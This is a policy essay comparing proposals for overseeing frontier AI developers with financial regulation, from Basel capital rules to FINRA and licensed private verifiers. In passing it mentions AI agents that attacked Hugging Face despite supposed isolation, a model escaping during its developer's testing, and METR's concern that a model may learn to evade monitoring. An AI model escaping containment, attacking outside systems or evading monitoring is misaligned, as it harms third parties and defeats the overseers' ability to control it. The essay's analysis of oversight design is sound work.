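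METR is not the developer, and it published all three figures, so bias doesn't explain the spread between them. It considered none of them a robust measurement. Replacing the developer with an independent tester therefore removes a conflict of interest but leaves the measurement uncertain.

METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its independent judgement depended partly on the developer's own numbers. The SEC's inspector general had a similar problem when his auditors accepted Bear Stearns's capital figures as reported.

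### The case for letting developers assess themselves

The best argument for letting AI companies assess their own models is the one Greenspan made for banks, that the firm knows the most about its own risks. Thomas points out that much of the information needed to judge a model is secret or exists only in the heads of the people who trained it. Governments also struggle to hire such people, and he estimates that good AI engineers earn roughly $1 million a year. Through its own monitoring, OpenAI discovered some of the incidents that METR reported, and an outsider testing the finished model would probably have missed them.

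In the German loan data, the banks' approved models ranked borrowers well but understated how many would default. By analogy, an AI regulator could rely on developers to find dangers and to compare one AI model with another, then decide for itself how much danger is acceptable.

Supporters of self-assessment also point to how fast AI changes. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, so a rule written for one version may not fit the next. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he warned that rules written too early could lock society into a bad system. This is a strong objection to detailed technical rules, and the Basel Committee spent five years negotiating Basel II. It is weaker against rules that a regulator can revise quickly or that require only disclosure, and Ball himself supported California's SB 53 as a transparency measure. Some financial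 rules also change fast. Thomas describes a system in which minor changes take effect on publication and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them.

The record of crude rules also supports self-assessment, because banks got round Basel I by selling their safest loans. Crude rules worked better in banking as a backstop to models, which is how regulators now use the leverage ratio. A backstop needs a simple measure with some connection to failure, and Haldane and Madouros found that leverage had such a connection among the largest banks. Nobody has shown that the amount of computing used in training predicts harm from AI in the same way, so this argument for self-assessment is stronger for AI than it was for banking.

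METR makes a more modest case for informal arrangements. It thinks evaluators and developers can more easily work out what a good outside assessment looks like without the friction of a formal regulatory relationship. That is a good reason to experiment now, as long as nobody treats the experiments as a substitute for oversight.

### Proposals and the faults they would mend

Most proposals modelled on financial regulation address one or two of the banking faults and leave the others alone.

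| Proposal | Counterpart in finance | Main fault it would address |
|---|---|---|
| Limits that ignore the developer's estimate | Leverage ratio, output floor | The firm gains from a low estimate |
| Fixed requirements alongside risk estimates | Leverage and risk-based ratios together | The firm passes but is still unsafe |
| Capital or automatic buffers | Basel capital ratios | Nobody acts on a known danger |
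| Continuous supervision | Bank examiners | Dangers arise between formal reviews |
| Licensed private verifiers | Bank supervision, on Ball's account | Officials lack staff and expertise |
| Industry-funded standards body | FINRA | The firm can leave |

### Limits and fixed requirements

Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, based on effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Developers would then save nothing by underestimating a model's danger. But effective compute depends on an estimate of how efficient the algorithms are, and the developer knows most about that. If two developers each use 10^26 operations and one has algorithms that are twice as efficient, its effective compute is 2 × 10^26, and it can lower its fee by not disclosing the improvement. The fee also has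 the leverage ratio's weakness, because a careful developer pays as much as a careless one for a run of the same size.

A closer counterpart to the output floor would be a minimum set of safeguards for every frontier model, whatever the developer's tests find. It could include isolating test systems from the internet and monitoring AI agents working inside the company. The minimum would have to be a list rather than a percentage like the output floor's 72.5%, because safeguards have no common scale. Regulators would also have to check that developers followed it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated.

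Ball would use a company's spending on research and development, rather than the size of its models, to decide whether such rules cover it. Companies get a tax deduction for this spending, so they track it carefully and, if anything, tend to overstate it. Officials would therefore have less reason to worry that a developer had understated it to escape the rules. The figure would only help decide which companies to cover, because it doesn't measure how dangerous their models are.

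Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for outcomes that society won't accept. They describe one way to do the same for AI, in which developers would have to model the risks of their systems, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

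Each risk model would follow a chain of events from the AI model to the harm. Suppose 10 groups a year seriously try to use an AI model for an attack, 10% of them get past its safeguards, 20% of those get useful help, and 5% of those succeed. That gives 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one every hundred years. But groups that can defeat the safeguards are probably more skilled than average. If 25% of those that get useful help succeed, instead of 5%, the estimate rises to one attack every twenty years. Touzet and colleagues stress that risk models should account for such dependence between steps, which plays the same role as the correlation R in the Basel formula.

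This would improve on current practice because the regulator, not the developer, would set the acceptable level of risk. But the developer would still supply the inputs, as banks do under Basel II, and auditors would have few past attacks to check them against. Touzet and colleagues also cite finance as a sector where risk modelling has reduced risk, a claim that needs qualification after 2008.

The fixed half of the plan protects better against a wrong estimate, but it is also harder to build. Engineers can show that a structure will bear a given load because they understand how it works. AI developers can't give a similar guarantee about what a model will do, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems. For now, fixed requirements can apply only to what surrounds a model, such as its access to networks and the people who may use it.

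### Capital held against AI risk

A direct copy of Basel would require an AI developer to hold more equity the more dangerous its models were. This would give it a financial reason to make them safer, and the money could compensate some victims. For a developer with $20 billion of revenue, a reserve of 20% of revenue would be $4 billion, which would cover a serious data breach but only a tiny fraction of the cost of a pandemic. Money also can't reverse deaths, whereas most losses that bank capital absorbs are financial.

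The larger difficulty is setting the risk weight. A regulator can give a corporate loan a weight of 100% because it has decades of default data. It has no comparable basis for giving one AI model twice the weight of another, so it would probably have to ask the developer for an estimate, and the developer, like the banks, would gain from a low one.

Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes Basel-style buffers for models that developers use internally. The buffers would be based on three measures instead of money: effective compute at risk, the total hours that testers have spent attacking a system, and a score for how robustly it is aligned. If a developer's capabilities grew faster, stronger safeguards would automatically become compulsory. A government clearinghouse would also pass reports of dangerous abilities and security breaches to experts who could defend against them.

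The automatic trigger is the valuable part, because it would remove the discretion that the SEC's staff failed to use. The measures are less convincing. A developer could log thousands of testing hours with inexperienced testers, and there is no accepted way to score alignment. Any score that triggered costly safeguards would also give developers a reason to influence it, just as capital requirements gave banks a reason to influence their estimates of default probability. Mehta lists seven ways the system could fail and sketches exercises to test it, but nobody has yet tried it on a real developer.

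### Continuous supervision

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills (2025) argues that governments should supervise frontier developers, giving officials the power to gather information and wide discretion in using it. He would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and where the goal matters more than the risk of giving officials so much discretion, and he thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

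The proposal fits the way AI risks arise. METR wrote that a review before release cannot show whether a model is learning to evade monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to the company's systems. Supervision is also affordable because there are only a few frontier developers. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working on each of the eight largest US bank holding companies, while the SEC's monitoring teams had three. Physical presence probably matters less in AI than access to logs, staff and models, though testing a model's internal workings on site would reduce the risk of theft.

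Bank supervision has a mixed record even with far more staff and power than the SEC had. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) begins with the 2023 failures of Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, three of the four largest bank failures in US history by assets. The Federal Reserve's own review that April found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had seen many of the bank's problems and had the legal power to act, but did not make the bank fix them in time. An AI supervisor would therefore need both access to firms and deadlines after which restrictions take effect automatically.

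Officials who spend years with one company may also come to share its outlook, as SEC staff seem to have done. Bank regulators reduce this risk by rotating examiners and by comparing how several banks handle the same issue. Similar comparisons of AI developers would be easy to organise but limited, because there are so few companies.

### Licensed private verifiers

Ball proposes instead that a government commission license private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to take part. Those that were certified would be audited every year and protected from lawsuits by people harmed when a customer misused their models. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or deceitfully. The protection would not cover harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own testing, as in the Hugging Face attack.

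As in bank supervision, the verifiers would check how a firm manages its risks instead of approving each product. According to Wiblin, Ball would have verifiers issue "matters requiring attention", the notices that US bank examiners use to tell a bank what to fix. Some of the warnings left open at Silicon Valley Bank were notices of this kind. The hosts of the podcast Central Air discussed the idea with Ball shortly before he was due to join OpenAI. The podcast noted that banks still fail after hundreds of years of trial and error in regulating them.

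The CSE program seems a closer match than ordinary bank supervision, because Ball's liability shield would attract developers much as the SEC's lower capital charges attracted investment banks. Both arrangements are voluntary, so the authorities have a reason not to be too strict in case firms leave. Ball's shield would benefit the public only if the standards that come with it reduced harm more than the threat of lawsuits would have.

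Congress is considering a mandatory version. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Supporters writing in Fortune (2026) pointed out that drug companies don't get the final say on whether their trial results are good enough. A mandatory rule would stop firms from leaving, which they could still do under Ball's voluntary system.

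The main objection to these proposals, made in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a separate OpenAI proposal under which developers would also hire their own auditor. Tech Policy Press has found existing assessors vulnerable because many are small and can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Finance offers a warning, since the banks that built CDOs chose and paid the agencies that gave the CDOs AAA ratings.

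Ball anticipates a race towards lenient verifiers. If a verifier were negligent, the government could revoke its licence and every developer it had certified would lose its liability protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid lax verifiers. Thomas replies that this pressure is weak when a verifier has only a few members. Officials might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a verifier that covered half the industry, because this would punish careful developers along with the careless one, just as the SEC had reason to hesitate before expelling an investment bank.

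A simpler fix is to have a public body choose the verifier and collect the fee. Pressure from others could also make developers accept audits. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief and the founder of a new institute for AI audits, expects that business customers, insurers or investors may demand them (Fortune, 2026). The institute's funders include current and former employees of AI companies, though not executives. Leicht broadly supports Ball's approach but discusses other limits in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, including how it would cope with AI powerful enough to transform society and with governments that treat AI as a security matter.

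The AI Frontiers essay prefers to make developers buy liability insurance, because an insurer would lose its own money if it judged the risk badly. This addresses the fault more directly than certification does. But AIG also had its own money at stake when it sold protection on the safest slices of CDOs, and it needed a government rescue in September 2008. Insurers' capacity is also small compared with the possible losses. Thomas reports that the pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. The government insures the losses above that.

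Insurers may not want to cover AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how insurers often act as private regulators but are pulling back from AI. In a post for LawAI, an author who works for an AI insurer asks whether outside verification will build trust or turn into box-ticking. According to Thomas, cybersecurity insurers took decades to improve their customers' behaviour, and then mostly got them to adopt familiar precautions such as installing software updates promptly. Such precautions would help with ordinary AI risks, but not much with dangers that nobody has dealt with before.

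### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Google published a similar plan in June. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. Thomas, who describes these plans, had himself proposed an AI version of FINRA in April.

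FINRA's important feature is that broker-dealers must join it to trade securities with the public. Compulsory membership of an AI body would stop developers from leaving. It would also weaken Anthropic's argument for dropping its general pledge to pause, because every member would face the same rules. Thomas adds that the law could exempt members from antitrust rules when they cooperate on safety. Industry funding would let the body match companies' pay for engineers.

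The obvious danger is that AI developers would capture the body that oversees them. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen, some of them very powerful. He would give independent directors a majority of two or three seats and let the supervising agency write a rule itself if the body failed to. He would pay for the body with a charge on companies that sell computing power, so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share. The rules would cover models that developers use only internally, and the staff who audit developers would be separate from those who design the tests.

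These safeguards do more to stop a body favouring its members than to stop it repeating their mistakes. Developers would supply much of the expertise and lend staff to help draft the rules, so a shared blind spot would probably pass into the standards. FINRA existed from July 2007, and the broker-dealers of Bear Stearns and Lehman were members. But its authority covered only the broker-dealers, while the dangerous borrowing was spread across each group. An AI body that covered released models but not training and internal use would have the same gap.

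Making the SEC the supervisor would again leave supervision to an agency without the necessary expertise. Thomas notes that the SEC has more experience than any other agency in overseeing such bodies, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models. That supervisor would have the expertise that the SEC's monitors lacked when they reviewed Bear Stearns's mortgage models, but it would still need the authority and willingness to overrule a developer.
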